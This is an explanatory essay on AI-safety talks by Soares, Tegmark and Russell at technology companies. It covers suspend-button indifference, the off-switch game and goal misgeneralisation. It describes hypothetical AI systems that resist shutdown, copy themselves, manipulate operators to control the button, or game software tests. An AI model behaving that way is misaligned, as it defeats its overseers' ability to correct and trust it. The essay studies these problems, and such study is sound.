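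The other difficulty is that the program maximises its *expected* score, so it keeps adding water even when the cauldron is almost certainly full. Suppose the cauldron is full with probability 0.99, and another bucket, in case there is a leak, would make it 0.999. The expected score rises by 0.009, and nothing in the score counts against fetching the bucket, so the broom fetches it. The next bucket might raise the probability to 0.9999, adding another 0.0009. The gains shrink but never become negative. Soares stresses that the broom doesn't get a point per bucket. Its score can never exceed 1, but it floods the workshop because it keeps fetching water to bring its expected score closer to that limit.

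By Mickey's own preferences, a bucket that adds 0.009 is worth fetching only if it raises the chance of a flood by less than nine in 10,000. If the risk is that someone dies, the limit is about nine in a billion. Mickey would stop long before reaching either limit, without calculating it.

A programmer might fix this by subtracting points for effort. With a penalty of 0.01 per bucket, the bucket worth 0.009 would lower the score, and the broom would stop. This works for buckets, and it suggests that the flood depends partly on a carelessly designed score. But the penalty covers only the actions the programmer thought of. If carrying a bucket is penalized and diverting a river is not, the program can still raise its score by diverting the river.

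At Stanford, Yudkowsky considered a more general penalty for any change to the world and found it hard to define. A machine under such a penalty that cured someone's cancer might make sure the patient died anyway, to keep the death statistics the same. Soares leaves out this discussion and mentions in a footnote that researchers were still trying to express "don't try too hard" mathematically.

He also warns that a system with a modest overall task might contain parts that maximise something else, such as efficient use of memory. If its designers can't tell whether one of those parts has become a resourceful maximiser, giving the whole system a safe goal may not help them.

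### The suspend button

Mickey tries the obvious response, switching the broom off, and ends up with more brooms. Soares considers this realistic for a system good enough at prediction. Like Bostrom's paperclip machine, it has a reason to stay on, so it might, for example, copy itself to the internet or trick its programmers into thinking it is safer than it is.

Soares claims that designers have to do extra work to make it possible to shut down a capable system, not that shutdown is impossible. He adds that programmers shouldn't run code that would try to resist a shutdown, even if they are sure the attempt would fail.

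Mickey could try including the button in the score:

| Button | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Cauldron full | 1 |
| Off | Cauldron empty | 0 |
| On | Broom suspended | 1 |
| On | Broom still running | 0 |

This needs a definition of "suspended" without loopholes. Otherwise the broom could build a second broom to keep carrying water, then suspend itself and still technically comply. Even with a perfect definition, the broom now has a reason to manipulate its operators. If it has a 0.99 chance of filling the cauldron and a 0.999 chance of suspending itself properly, getting somebody to press the button is worth 0.009. If its chance of suspending itself properly were only 0.9, keeping people away from the button would be worth 0.09.

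Soares therefore separates the normal score from the suspend score and looks for a way to combine them that meets three conditions:

1. An operator can switch from one score to the other, for example by pressing a button.
2. The system has no incentive to control which score is active.
3. If the system's normal work might accidentally break the switch, it has an incentive to prevent that.

Under the third condition, a broom splashing water around the workshop should take care to keep the button's wiring dry.

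One proposal is to make the system indifferent to the button by adding a correction, θ, to the suspend score:

θ = best expected normal score − best expected suspend score

With the numbers above, θ is 0.99 − 0.999 = −0.009. If somebody presses the button, the broom's expected utility is 0.999 − 0.009 = 0.99, the same as if nobody does. The broom gains nothing by causing or preventing a press, so the proposal meets the second condition.

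It fails the third for almost the same reason. Suppose water gets into the wiring, and the broom's attempts to suspend itself would now succeed only 20 percent of the time. The best suspend score falls to 0.2, θ rises to 0.79, and the total is again 0.99. The correction fully offsets the loss from the broken button, so the broom gains nothing from a working one. If a software update deleted the code that reads the button and, by freeing some memory, raised the chance of filling the cauldron to 0.991, the broom would approve it.

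Soares says the formula is equivalent to setting the probability of a press to zero. The system won't deliberately tamper with the button, but it also has no reason to preserve it, so it will let an update remove the button as dead code, or it will build helpers that ignore the button.

At Stanford, Yudkowsky went on to another attempt, which looks for a plan that is best given the chance of a button press that the plan itself produces. Often no such plan exists, and an amended version has solutions that he described only as odd. Soares skips these. Before he even reaches the formula for θ, he says that the state of the art isn't much more advanced than the simple score that includes the button. He cites one paper that he wrote with three colleagues and another by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong. Orseau worked at DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, so some of the little existing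 work came from inside the company. (Stuart Russell later brought technology companies a different approach, the off-switch game, in which a machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them switch it off.)

Soares also posted the transcript on a forum for effective altruists, under the title *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*, and a reader there suggested another flaw. Because θ depends on how well the broom expects to do its normal job, the broom would score higher when suspended if it overestimated its chance of success. If the true chance of filling the cauldron is 0.99 and the broom puts it at 1, it gains 0.01. The objection seems right if the broom can influence its own forecasts. Designers could use a separate forecaster, but they would then have to protect it from the broom.

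### Learned goals and today's language models

Soares says that nobody can specify by hand what a cat looks like, but people can write a program that learns to recognise cats. Similarly, he says, programmers may be able to write one that learns what people value, without having to list everything that people care about.

Soares uses written scores partly because of how MIRI approached research. In chess, an unlimited computer could search every possible game and find a winning move if there was one, so the remaining problem is to do something similar with less computing power. Soares says that even with an unlimited computer, he couldn't write a program that put a strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects. He concludes that researchers are missing ideas as well as hardware. The simple score makes it easier to see which ideas are missing, but somebody still has to show that the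 same problems arise in the systems people build.

Many people ask why programmers can't just tell a very intelligent machine to do what they mean. Soares answers, much as Bostrom does, that understanding what people want doesn't make a machine want it too. He also thinks mistaken goals are worse than mistaken beliefs. A false belief usually makes a system less successful, which gives it a reason to correct the belief. A mistaken goal doesn't lower the system's score, because the system measures success by that same goal.

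Soares then draws an analogy with natural selection, which "optimised" human brains only for passing on genes but produced people who want love, justice and good food, and who use birth control. He expects something similar from *gradient descent*, the standard method of training neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers in whatever direction improves its score. The resulting system may have goals that match the intended ones during training but differ from them in new situations. Developers therefore need to be able to examine the system's internal workings to check its goals. He repeated the worry to Nautilus, saying he largely expected methods based on rewarding good behaviour and punishing bad behaviour to fail.

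Evolution is only one example, and it had no foresight. Unlike evolution, developers can at least try to inspect the mind they are training, notice that its goals are drifting and change the training. Soares grants that human creativity and foresight can probably improve on natural selection, but he is talking about reaching general intelligence, not about getting the goals right. The comparison shows that training for one thing can produce a mind that wants another, but not how often this will happen when people are trying to prevent it.

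Today's language models are much closer to this trained system than to Mickey's program. Developers train them on explicit objectives, such as predicting the next piece of text or producing answers that people rate highly. But the finished model has no line of code that scores the state of the workshop, and it doesn't normally choose its words by searching for the action with the highest score. The bucket arithmetic therefore doesn't apply directly, and there is no written score to add θ to. Language models can also usually tell that a person who wants a full cauldron doesn't want a flood, so Mickey's omission looks less typical than it did in 2017.

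The broom is still a fair illustration of some training. If developers reward a model for passing software tests, the model may learn to pass them without doing the job properly. A hand-written example can't show whether a trained model will pursue a goal as single-mindedly as the broom does, because that depends on the particular model.

### Rockets, space probes and computer security

Soares says he thinks alignment is hard mainly because he has worked on it and found it hard. He then offers three comparisons from engineering.

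Soares compares narrow AI, such as the software in self-driving cars, to aeroplanes and general AI to rockets. Both rely on materials science and aerodynamics, but a far higher proportion of rockets blow up, because they endure more stress and small faults do more damage. Similarly, a capable AI system could take into account that its operators can affect its success and that it can affect what they believe. A small flaw in its goals could then lead it to deceive them, where a simpler system would only give a wrong answer.

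The comparison is flawed because engineers can measure the heat and pressure on a rocket, but nobody has a comparable measure of the strain that intelligence puts on a design. A more capable AI system may also be better at understanding instructions, whereas a faster rocket is no better at following its flight plan. Soares can answer this with his point about understanding and goals, but his argument then depends on that point, and the rocket only illustrates it.

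Soares uses space probes as an example because engineers can't bring one back for repairs. They can send it new software, but only if the antenna, the receiver and the code that installs updates all still work. He describes NASA having three teams write the same program independently and then taking a majority vote of their outputs, which he notes is more care than goes into a new version of WhatsApp. If each version fails 1 percent of the time and the failures are independent, a majority fails only about 0.03 percent of the time.

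A probe is out of reach because it is millions of miles away, but people can physically get to the computers that run an AI system. The system is like a probe only if it resists correction or has copied itself elsewhere, so the comparison depends on the argument about the suspend button. Companies can also release a system to a few users first and fix what goes wrong. That helps only if problems show up while the system is still easy to correct, which was also the central issue in Bostrom's treacherous turn. NASA's voting might not work as well for AI either, since three systems trained on similar data in similar ways could easily share a flaw.

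In computer security, a dozen minor weaknesses may cause no trouble in ordinary use until an attacker combines them. Soares thinks a powerful search for high scores is dangerous in a similar way, because the highest scores often lie in strange situations the programmer never imagined. His best example is an experiment by Bird and Layzell, who used an evolutionary program to design a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal. The program wasn't especially clever, but it found a solution its makers hadn't considered. It turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio and replayed a signal from the test equipment.

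Unlike a hacker, an AI system has no aim of getting past safeguards unless something has already gone wrong with its goals. Soares largely accepts this, and says that trying to outsmart an arbitrarily intelligent adversary is a losing game. He wants designers to build systems that never start searching for ways around their safeguards. He doesn't draw the more comforting lesson from security, that most software has holes and people patch them after attacks and carry on. Bostrom's reply that some mistakes are too large to survive would apply here, but the comparison with hackers doesn't support it.

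### What Soares took from Yudkowsky

To show how quickly AI might improve, Soares uses an example that seems made for his audience. He says that Google could buy a promising start-up and give it huge numbers of GPUs, the chips used to train AI systems. Problems that had looked a decade away might then need solutions within a year. He combines this prospect of fast progress with orthogonality, instrumental convergence and the difficulty of alignment to argue that the work is urgent.

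Soares's example came from an earlier talk by Yudkowsky at Stanford. In MIRI's transcript of that talk, Google buys the company and runs its code on 100,000 GPUs. A listener at Google might reasonably have felt that Soares was talking about them. MIRI's copy of Soares's transcript also includes a comparison with DeepMind's progress in Go. The copy from April 2017 lacks it, so he may not have said it at Google.

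He inherited a great deal more, including the cauldron, the scores, the formula for θ and the comparisons with rockets, space probes and security. Even the film stills may be Yudkowsky's. Their file names in the Google transcript are dated 4 May 2016, the same month as the Stanford talk. (Soares did raise the penalty for killing someone from 1,000 points to 1,000,000. Yudkowsky had remarked that it should probably be a bit more.)

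| | Stanford, May 2016 | Google, by April 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening argument | Consistent choices imply a score | Software can't rebel against its own code |
| Broom | Score and its consequences | Score, prediction and search |
| Suspend button | Indifference, then further attempts | Indifference only |
| Google buys a company | 100,000 GPUs | "Huge numbers" of GPUs |

The changes do suit programmers. Yudkowsky opened with the theory of rational choice, illustrated by a traveller with circular preferences among three Californian cities who would pay for Uber rides for ever. He also discussed self-modifying agents and told a long fable about a machine that maximises smiles. Soares drops all this and starts with source code. He says that most programmers intuitively understand orthogonality.

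Soares discusses the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics but doesn't mention Peter Norvig, who would have been a good local reference. Norvig had sat in Battelle's audience at Google in 2005, and Yudkowsky quoted him on why the laws wouldn't work.

MIRI also considered the talk suitable for non-engineers. Its newsletter, reposted by the Future of Life Institute as *MIRI's May 2017 Newsletter* (2017), described the talk as "probably the best general introduction" to MIRI's alignment work, and MIRI (2017) recommended it to newcomers during its end-of-year fundraiser. Soares told Nautilus the story of the broom without the equations, which its readers might not have welcomed, but he made the same argument.

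Soares told the engineers that the problem was critically important but that this didn't mean "we're screwed", and he encouraged anyone interested to try some small versions of the problems. He suggested reading MIRI's research agendas and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which was co-written by researchers at Google's own AI group, Google Brain. He did not ask anyone to stop building AI, though he would years later.

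The invitation also made sense for MIRI, since Google programmers were an obvious group to recruit from. According to MIRI's review of 2017, the organisation was changing its recruitment that year to reach more people with engineering backgrounds, and it held summer trials for software engineers. The review doesn't connect this with the Google talk.

The transcript ends with the invitation and includes no questions. MIRI published the question session from Stanford, so there may have been no session at Google, or nobody may have transcribed it. The comments on *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause* came from forum readers, and nothing indicates that any of them attended the talk. One reader objected that Soares had set aside consciousness too quickly, because a future in which conscious machines gradually replaced people might not be a disaster. Someone writing for MIRI replied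 that a machine that shared human values would also care about the welfare of other conscious machines.

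## Max Tegmark and Life 3.0 at technology companies, 2017–18

Unlike Soares, Max Tegmark came to Google with a book to sell. He is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the nonprofit that had reposted Soares's Google transcript. His *Life 3.0: Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* came out on 29 August 2017. The publisher's page, Knopf Doubleday's *Media Center*, lists a tour of Boston, Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco and Seattle. (At an MIT panel a few days before publication, transcribed in CBMM's *Discussion Panel*, Tegmark recommended the book as "a great doorstop".)

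### The visits to Microsoft and Google

The evidence that Tegmark presented *Life 3.0* at technology companies is one sentence in his own institute's newsletter. In *FLI September, 2017 Newsletter*, Kumar (2017) reported on 15 October that Tegmark had given talks on the West Coast, "including at Microsoft and Google headquarters". Kumar doesn't give the talks' dates, hosts or lengths, or say whether either was part of a speaker series. September is the most likely month, since the sentence appears in that month's news.

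Both visits fitted the publisher's route, as Microsoft has its headquarters near Seattle and Google south of San Francisco. Bostrom's 2014 schedule had combined a visit to Microsoft with a public event at Town Hall Seattle. Town Hall also presented Tegmark, this time in a Lutheran church.

It is easy to confuse the Google visit with an earlier one. Rocket Reviews' *Max Tegmark* reproduces the description of a Talks at Google recording from the company's office in Cambridge, Massachusetts, but he was there to discuss *Our Mathematical Universe*, his book about the ultimate nature of reality. (The best-documented lecture of the *Life 3.0* tour took place in the other Cambridge.)

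Kumar doesn't report what the employees asked or what Tegmark answered. The argument Tegmark was making that autumn is recorded in the book, in interviews and in descriptions of his public talks, but these don't show what he said at Microsoft or Google.

### Intelligence without biology

Tegmark defines intelligence as the "ability to accomplish complex goals", according to a reader's notes on *Life 3.0* at sive.rs. He defines life as a process that can retain its complexity and replicate. Neither definition requires cells or brains, so a machine could in principle be both intelligent and alive.

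The title refers to the third of three stages of life. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site that interviewed him before his talk there, describes Life 1.0 as simple biology, Life 2.0 as human culture and Life 3.0 as the age of AI. The description of his San Francisco event, the Commonwealth Club's *Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, explains the difference in terms of hardware and software. A bacterium inherits both its body, or hardware, and its behaviour, or software. A person can learn new software, such as a language, but can't redesign their body, whereas Life 3.0 could redesign both.

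Tegmark bases the possibility of such machines on physics. In the abstract of a later talk, Network Science Institute's *Life 3.0* (2018), he describes intelligence as a kind of information processing performed by moving elementary particles, and says that no law of physics prevents people from building machines more intelligent than themselves in every way. The argument has roughly four steps:

1. A human brain consists of ordinary matter.
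2. It is intelligent because of how that matter processes information, not because it is alive.
3. Other kinds of matter can process information in the same ways, much as a chess program can run on a phone or a laptop.
4. Nothing suggests that the human brain is the best possible arrangement.

The fourth step is easy to accept, since a brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about as much power as a dim light bulb, while a data centre has neither limit. The second step is more controversial, but someone who thinks biology matters for consciousness can still accept it for intelligence, because Tegmark defines intelligence only by what a system can accomplish.

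He makes the same separation when he discusses danger. In Future of Life Institute's *Life 3.0* (2017), an edited interview for his institute's podcast, he says that a person running from a heat-seeking missile doesn't care whether it has experiences. Consciousness matters to him because people would have different duties towards a helper robot that felt something, and because a universe with nobody to experience it would be "a giant waste of space". He could therefore answer the reader who complained that Soares had set consciousness aside too quickly by saying that a machine could kill everyone whether or not it was conscious, though its consciousness would matter greatly to whether its survival was any consolation.

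Such machines are physically possible, but that doesn't mean anyone will build them. Tegmark doesn't claim to know when they will arrive. He says that leading researchers totally disagree, with some expecting superhuman AI within decades and others in hundreds of years or never.

In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work*, Tegmark responded to the argument that intelligent machines are a long way off because nobody understands how the brain produces intelligence. He asked whether the host had crossed the Atlantic in a mechanical bird. People built aeroplanes without first copying birds, and they might build intelligent machines without first explaining brains. This is a good reply to the sceptic, but it makes the safety problem look worse, because if developers can build an intelligent machine without understanding intelligence,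 they may also be unable to tell what the machine is trying to do.

### Competence with the wrong goals

*FLI August, 2017 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2017) quotes Tegmark's shortest statement of the danger from the book: "The real risk with AGI isn't malice but competence." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of tasks people can.) This condenses Bostrom's argument about goals, and it follows fairly directly from Tegmark's definition of intelligence, which applies to any goals, good or bad.

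Giving a machine a good goal once may not be enough. Tegmark told the podcast that he didn't want machines that were excited about helping people at first but later got bored with it, as children do with Lego. This worry seems to conflict with Bostrom's view that a capable agent tends to protect its goals, including good ones. But designers might give a system a vague goal, which it would interpret differently as it learned more, and the system might not have settled goals while still developing. So Tegmark's worry applies mainly to the period before a system starts protecting its goals.

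Somebody must still decide what a reliable machine should do. Tegmark asks whether the goals should be Donald Trump's, Hillary Clinton's or those of ISIS, and says the decision can't be left to "tech nerds like myself". This would be a slightly uncomfortable point at a technology company, because an engineer who solved the technical problem completely would still have no special authority to choose the goals.

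For near-term work, Tegmark recommends making ordinary software more reliable. He says people can hardly trust a superintelligent machine if they can't build a laptop that does what they want instead of freezing. He told GeekWire that he would like to see provably bug-free software, perhaps marked by a small shield on the screen, like the lock for a secure web connection.

Proving software correct helps against hackers, because most hacks exploit bugs, but it does much less about wrong goals. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so Soares's enchanted broom could run provably correct software and still flood the workshop. Tegmark calls reliable software a stepping stone towards harder questions, which seems fair, though the next step is a long way off.

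### A choice among futures

Tegmark differs most from Bostrom and Soares in that, after presenting the danger, he asks which future people would prefer. *Life 3.0* describes 12 possible worlds with superintelligence for readers to consider. If machines produced all goods and services, somebody would have to decide how to share the wealth, and people whose work nobody needed might have to find meaning elsewhere. These questions arise even if alignment succeeds, and a talk that consisted only of warnings would not cover them.

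Tegmark defends this approach with an analogy from career advice. In *What Would an A.I.-Influenced Society Look Like in 10,000 Years*, a Science Friday radio interview, he imagines asking a student where she wants to be in ten years and hearing that she might have cancer or be run over by a truck. He would much rather she described something she wanted, so that they could then discuss the obstacles. He thinks people plan for AI the way this student plans her career, because almost every film about the future is a dystopia, and that they may end up "paralyzed by fear".

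GeekWire reports that Tegmark calls his position "mindful optimism". He objects to people who describe Elon Musk as a doomsayer, and says that thinking through what might go wrong is "basic engineering", which he credits with getting people to the moon.

The obvious objection is that people can choose a future only if they can control the machines, and nobody has yet worked out how to bring about any of the good futures on Tegmark's list of 12. Someone who hears about abundance, longer planning horizons and a billion habitable planets may think that the hard part is choosing a future. The moon comparison could encourage the same mistake. NASA planned carefully, but a fire on the launch pad in 1967 still killed three astronauts. The agency was able to redesign the spacecraft and carry on, whereas Tegmark says that people may have only one chance with superintelligence.

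Tegmark said plainly on the podcast that a great future was "not going to happen automatically", and in an NPR article he called learning from mistakes an outdated strategy. *FLI October, 2017 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2017) quotes the article under its cheerful headline, *How To Make AI The Best Thing To Happen To Us*, which a reader could easily remember without his warning. The historian Yuval Noah Harari was gloomier in his response to the book, arguing that people are profoundly ill-prepared for future technology.

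The disagreement is partly about whether safety research can catch up. Tegmark described a race between the power of AI and people's wisdom in managing it. He told GeekWire that a race can be won by slowing the competitor or by running faster, and that slowing technology was "both unrealistic and perhaps undesirable". He therefore wanted governments to fund safety research as a standard part of computer science.

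Suppose safety research needs 20 more years at its present speed and dangerous AI is 15 years away. Speeding up the research by a third or slowing AI progress by a quarter would close the gap. If dangerous AI is only five years away, the research has to go four times as fast, and extra money may not achieve that because some work has to wait for earlier results. Tegmark's strategy is reasonable if the gap is small, but since he admits that nobody knows the dates, he has little basis for ruling out a large one.

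The optimistic frame probably makes the danger look more manageable than the argument justifies. It may still have been the better choice for persuading people to work on the problem, because an audience that thinks disaster is certain has no reason to act. The book's endorsements suggest that the frame could appeal widely. The University of Cambridge's listing for his lecture there, *Life 3.0* (2017), quotes praise from Bostrom and from Ray Kurzweil, who described the book as a guide to merging with machines.

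### Jobs, weapons and competition

Tegmark had publicly answered several questions that employees might have asked. On jobs, he told GeekWire that universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of work, was a "very interesting idea". He thought it completely naïve to expect everybody to be better off if nobody discussed how to share the gains. Without that discussion, he predicted more inequality and a less stable world.

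His institute was working directly with company leaders to oppose autonomous weapons. In August, Kumar reported an open letter in which the founders and chief executives of about 100 robotics and AI companies in 26 countries, including Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, urged the United Nations to ban them. By the time Tegmark spoke at Google's headquarters, two leaders of Google's best-known AI laboratory had publicly taken his institute's side on the issue. Asking people there to oppose autonomous weapons would have been less awkward than asking them to stop building more capable AI.

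The institute wanted competing AI developers to cooperate on safety. In January 2017, it had brought together more than 200 researchers and other thinkers at a conference in Asilomar, California, where they produced 23 principles for AI. One is that teams developing AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner cutting on safety standards". *FLI December, 2017 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2018) reports that more than 1,200 AI researchers signed the principles. The cooperation principle addresses a real problem but gives a company no particular reason to comply when its rival doesn't, because extra safety tests would still delay the company's work.

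Tegmark also treated technology companies as a possible danger. An excerpt from the book in Nautilus magazine, which Kumar listed in October, describes how AI and the companies developing it might try to rule the world.

### Cambridge and the other public talks

Tegmark lectured in Cambridge, England, on Sunday 29 October 2017, in a series run by the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The organisers scheduled 90 minutes, including questions, and the university's published recording runs 75 minutes. The lecture's abstract opens in almost the same words as his podcast interview two months earlier. Both say that people talk about AI disrupting jobs and enabling weapons, but that very few scientists seriously discuss the "elephant in the room", what happens when machines outsmart people at every task.

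| Occasion | How the surviving text introduces the subject |
|---|---|
| Institute podcast, 29 August 2017 | Jobs and weapons, then the elephant in the room |
| Commonwealth Club, San Francisco | Life's progress from bacteria to technology that designs itself |
| Cambridge lecture, 29 October 2017 | Jobs and weapons, then the elephant in the room |
| Network Science Institute, 7 February 2018 | Intelligence as information processing by particles |

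The Commonwealth Club's description also mentions jobs and weapons, but as some of the talk's subjects rather than as a contrast with its real subject. The race between power and wisdom recurs in the podcast, the GeekWire interview and the NPR article. Tegmark clearly reused stock passages for different audiences, which makes it more likely that he used some of them at Microsoft and Google too. The reuse doesn't show which ones he used there, or whether he added anything for employees.

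The 2018 abstract is weak evidence that he could vary the emphasis. The abstracts focused on the physics for a research institute and the elephant for the public in Cambridge. But abstracts are written to attract an audience, and both ideas are in the book, so he may well have covered both in each talk.

References to Google's own work would be poor evidence that Tegmark tailored his talk to the company, since he also used such an example with a general audience. In his TED talk, which has subtitles on Amara, he describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaZero ignored 3,000 years of human experience of Go and became the best player by playing against itself. He can't have used that example at Google's headquarters that autumn, because DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, the first version to learn Go without human games, only after Kumar had reported the visit. GeekWire, a Seattle publication, wondered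 whether the first superhuman intelligence would come from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. Both companies are local to Seattle, so the article shows how easily a local reference can enter a standard story.

Kumar does not mention Tegmark asking employees at either company to do anything. In public, Tegmark asked people to complete an online survey about the future they wanted, to discuss the subject with friends in a bar, and to consider whether they owned their phones or their phones owned them. He also wanted more AI experts in government, because he thought politicians were "asleep at the wheel". A Google engineer could do any of these things, but only the government job required technical expertise.

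### The president of the Future of Life Institute

Tegmark had a stronger reason than most authors to stay on good terms with the companies, because his institute wanted their founders to sign letters and their researchers to adopt its principles. In October 2017, around the time of the visits, the institute also joined the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft and other technology companies had founded to develop good practice (Kumar, 2017, *FLI November, 2017 Newsletter*). In December his colleague Jessica Cussins spoke about AI policy at the Palo Alto office of the Chinese technology company Tencent.

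A person in that position might well avoid telling Google's staff to slow down. Tegmark's GeekWire interview is some evidence against this explanation, since he rejected slowing technology when speaking to the general public. If he said the same at Google, he was not softening his views for that audience. The institute's need for cooperation could still have influenced what he said everywhere, and comparing his talks would not reveal that.

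The institute's position later moved much closer to the strategy that Tegmark had called unrealistic in 2017. In a newsletter headline on 1 November 2025, the institute reported that more than 65,000 people had signed a call to ban the development of superintelligence.

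## Stuart Russell and Human Compatible at company events, 2019–20

Two years after Tegmark's tour, Stuart Russell published *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, in which he asked AI engineers to change the way they design machines. Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, where he directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). The book came out on 8 October 2019, according to CHAI's *Human Compatible Out In Stores* (2019). No recording of a visit to Google, Microsoft or any other technology company on this tour seems to be public, although Russell would have been an obvious guest for Talks at Google because he wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig.

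### One recording from a bank

Russell's only known recording in a corporate speaker series is from Talks at GS, run by the bank Goldman Sachs. The bank's page for the talk lists his subjects as innovation, the future of work and how society can adapt. It gives no date or host's name and doesn't mention *Human Compatible*, so the talk may not have been part of the book tour.

The bank quotes two passages. In one, Russell explains why AI had become topical. Researchers had struggled with speech recognition, object recognition and machine translation for 60 years, then brought them close to human level within a few years. If researchers kept solving long-standing problems, he said, they might solve the remaining ones too, and the field would reach its old goal of superhuman machine intelligence. In the other passage, he discusses conflicts between people's interests. "We can't all be ruler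 of the universe even if we want to," he told the bank. He said that moral philosophy and economics offered many answers to such conflicts, but no single one.

Goldman Sachs published no questions from its staff. The second passage begins with a question about trade-offs between people, but Russell may have asked it himself.

McKinsey also published an interview with Russell, *How to ensure artificial intelligence benefits society* (2020), in which he talks to James Manyika, then chairman of the consultancy's research arm. The interview was for McKinsey's readers and doesn't show what he would have told an audience of employees.

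Russell may still have visited a technology company that published no recording, since he lived near Silicon Valley. CHAI's *Stuart Russell's Recent Media Appearances* (2020) lists conferences, a public lecture and a United Nations summit but no company event. However, its dated events run only from May to September 2020, after the pandemic had closed most offices.

### The standard model

Two interviews outside companies document Russell's argument best. The first, for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), came out on the same day as *Human Compatible*. He gave the second to Carnegie Council (2020), an ethics organisation in New York, after speaking that morning at a large conference of AI researchers.

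In what Russell calls the *standard model* of AI, people give a machine a fixed objective, and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. A chess program tries to win, and a route planner tries to reach the airport. Russell says that engineers copied this from the idea that people are intelligent if their actions achieve their goals. He sees the same design in control theory, which minimises a cost, in economics, which maximises utility or profit, and in statistics, which minimises an expected loss. He told the Future of Life Institute that all these disciplines "have the same bug".

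Like Soares's enchanted broom, the machine wrongly treats its objective as the whole of what people want. A self-driving car told to go to the airport would have no reason to turn round if a hospital rang to say the passenger's child had had an accident.

Like Soares, Russell expects this mistake to become more dangerous as machines become more capable. He compares it to that of King Midas, who asked the gods to make everything he touched turn to gold and then starved.

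Soares used a fixed score to show how hard it is to write a safe one. Russell concludes that engineers should stop trying to write a complete score, partly because people don't fully know their own preferences. His example is the durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting. He has never tried durian, so he couldn't tell a machine whether he likes it.

Under his alternative, the machine's purpose is to help people get what they want, and it starts out uncertain about what that is. It learns from what people do, including what they ask for. It treats a request for coffee as evidence that somebody would like coffee, rather than as an order to get coffee regardless of the consequences. A machine designed this way has a reason to ask permission when its plan might affect something it doesn't know about.

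For the Carnegie Council, Russell applied this to Google software that had labelled a photograph of a person as a gorilla. He attributed the error to an objective that counted every mistake as equally bad. Suppose a program calculates a 98 percent chance that a photograph shows a gorilla and a 2 percent chance that it shows a person. If every error carries a penalty of 1, the expected penalty is 0.02 for the label "gorilla" and 0.98 for "person", so the program chooses "gorilla". If calling a person a gorilla carries a penalty of 1,000, the expected penalty for "gorilla" rises to 20, and the program chooses "person".

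Nobody has written down the real loss for each labeling error, and Russell says that about 20,000 categories of object allow some 400 million possible confusions. But a program may not need the exact figures. If asking a person carried a loss of 0.1, asking would be better than applying the label "gorilla" whenever the expected loss from a mistaken label was more than 5. Engineers already knew how to assign different losses to errors and how to let a program decline to answer. Russell wanted programs that were uncertain about the losses themselves, and he said in 2020 that this technology didn't exist.

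Russell told the Future of Life Institute that engineers can't assume their work is safe because they build only narrow tools that will never take over anything. Yann LeCun, for example, was working at AT&T on a system to read words and figures on cheques when he developed the convolutional neural network, a general technique that later transformed computer vision. This shows that narrow research can produce general techniques, though it doesn't show that a cheque reader is itself dangerous.

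### The off-switch game

Russell's best argument for uncertainty is a small mathematical model that he published with three Berkeley colleagues. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016) describes a robot that is considering an action and a human who can switch it off. The robot tries to maximise the human's utility, a number for how good an outcome is for her, but doesn't know the action's utility. It can act at once and bypass the switch, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off.

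Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the human and 0.4 to it being worth −10. The human knows which value is correct and chooses correctly.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 10 | 0 | 6 |

The robot should wait. It keeps the benefit when the action is good, and the human prevents the loss when the action is bad. Russell and his colleagues define the robot's incentive to leave the switch alone as

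Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here *U* is the action's utility, E is the average over the robot's beliefs, and π(*U*) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead. In the example, Δ is 6 − 2 = 4. They prove that if the human always chooses correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive when the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad. The proof resembles a standard result in decision theory, that free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

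The human's choice has to depend on whether the action is good. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth 1 and acting would be worth 2, so the robot would do better to act and treat her interruptions as random events.

The model also improves on the suspend button that Soares described at Google, where the correction θ gave the broom no reason to keep the button working. If the off switch fails 80 percent of the time, waiting is worth 6 − (0.4 × 0.8 × 10) = 2.8, so the robot would gain 3.2 by repairing the switch.

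None of this arithmetic appears in the passages that Goldman Sachs published. Russell included the game in his book, but in both interviews he explained the reasoning only in words. He told the Carnegie Council that a machine with a fixed objective would never let anyone switch it off, "because then it would fail". There is no evidence that he worked through the game for any company's employees.

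### When the robot would stop waiting

It is unrealistic to assume that the human always judges correctly. Suppose she is right with probability *q*, whether the action is good or bad, and the robot thinks the action is good with probability *p*. If a good action is worth +10 and a bad one −10, waiting has an expected value of 10(*p* + *q* − 1), and acting at once has an expected value of 10(2*p* − 1). Waiting is therefore better only if *q* is greater than *p*. A robot that is 60 percent sure the action is good will wait for a human who is right 90 percent of the time, but a robot that is 95 percent sure won't.

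Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss this problem themselves, saying it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to show a big red off switch to a toddler travelling alone to preschool. They also model a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. She lets the action go ahead with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β at 10 in the example, she is right about 73 percent of the time, and waiting is worth about 3.3, still better than 2.

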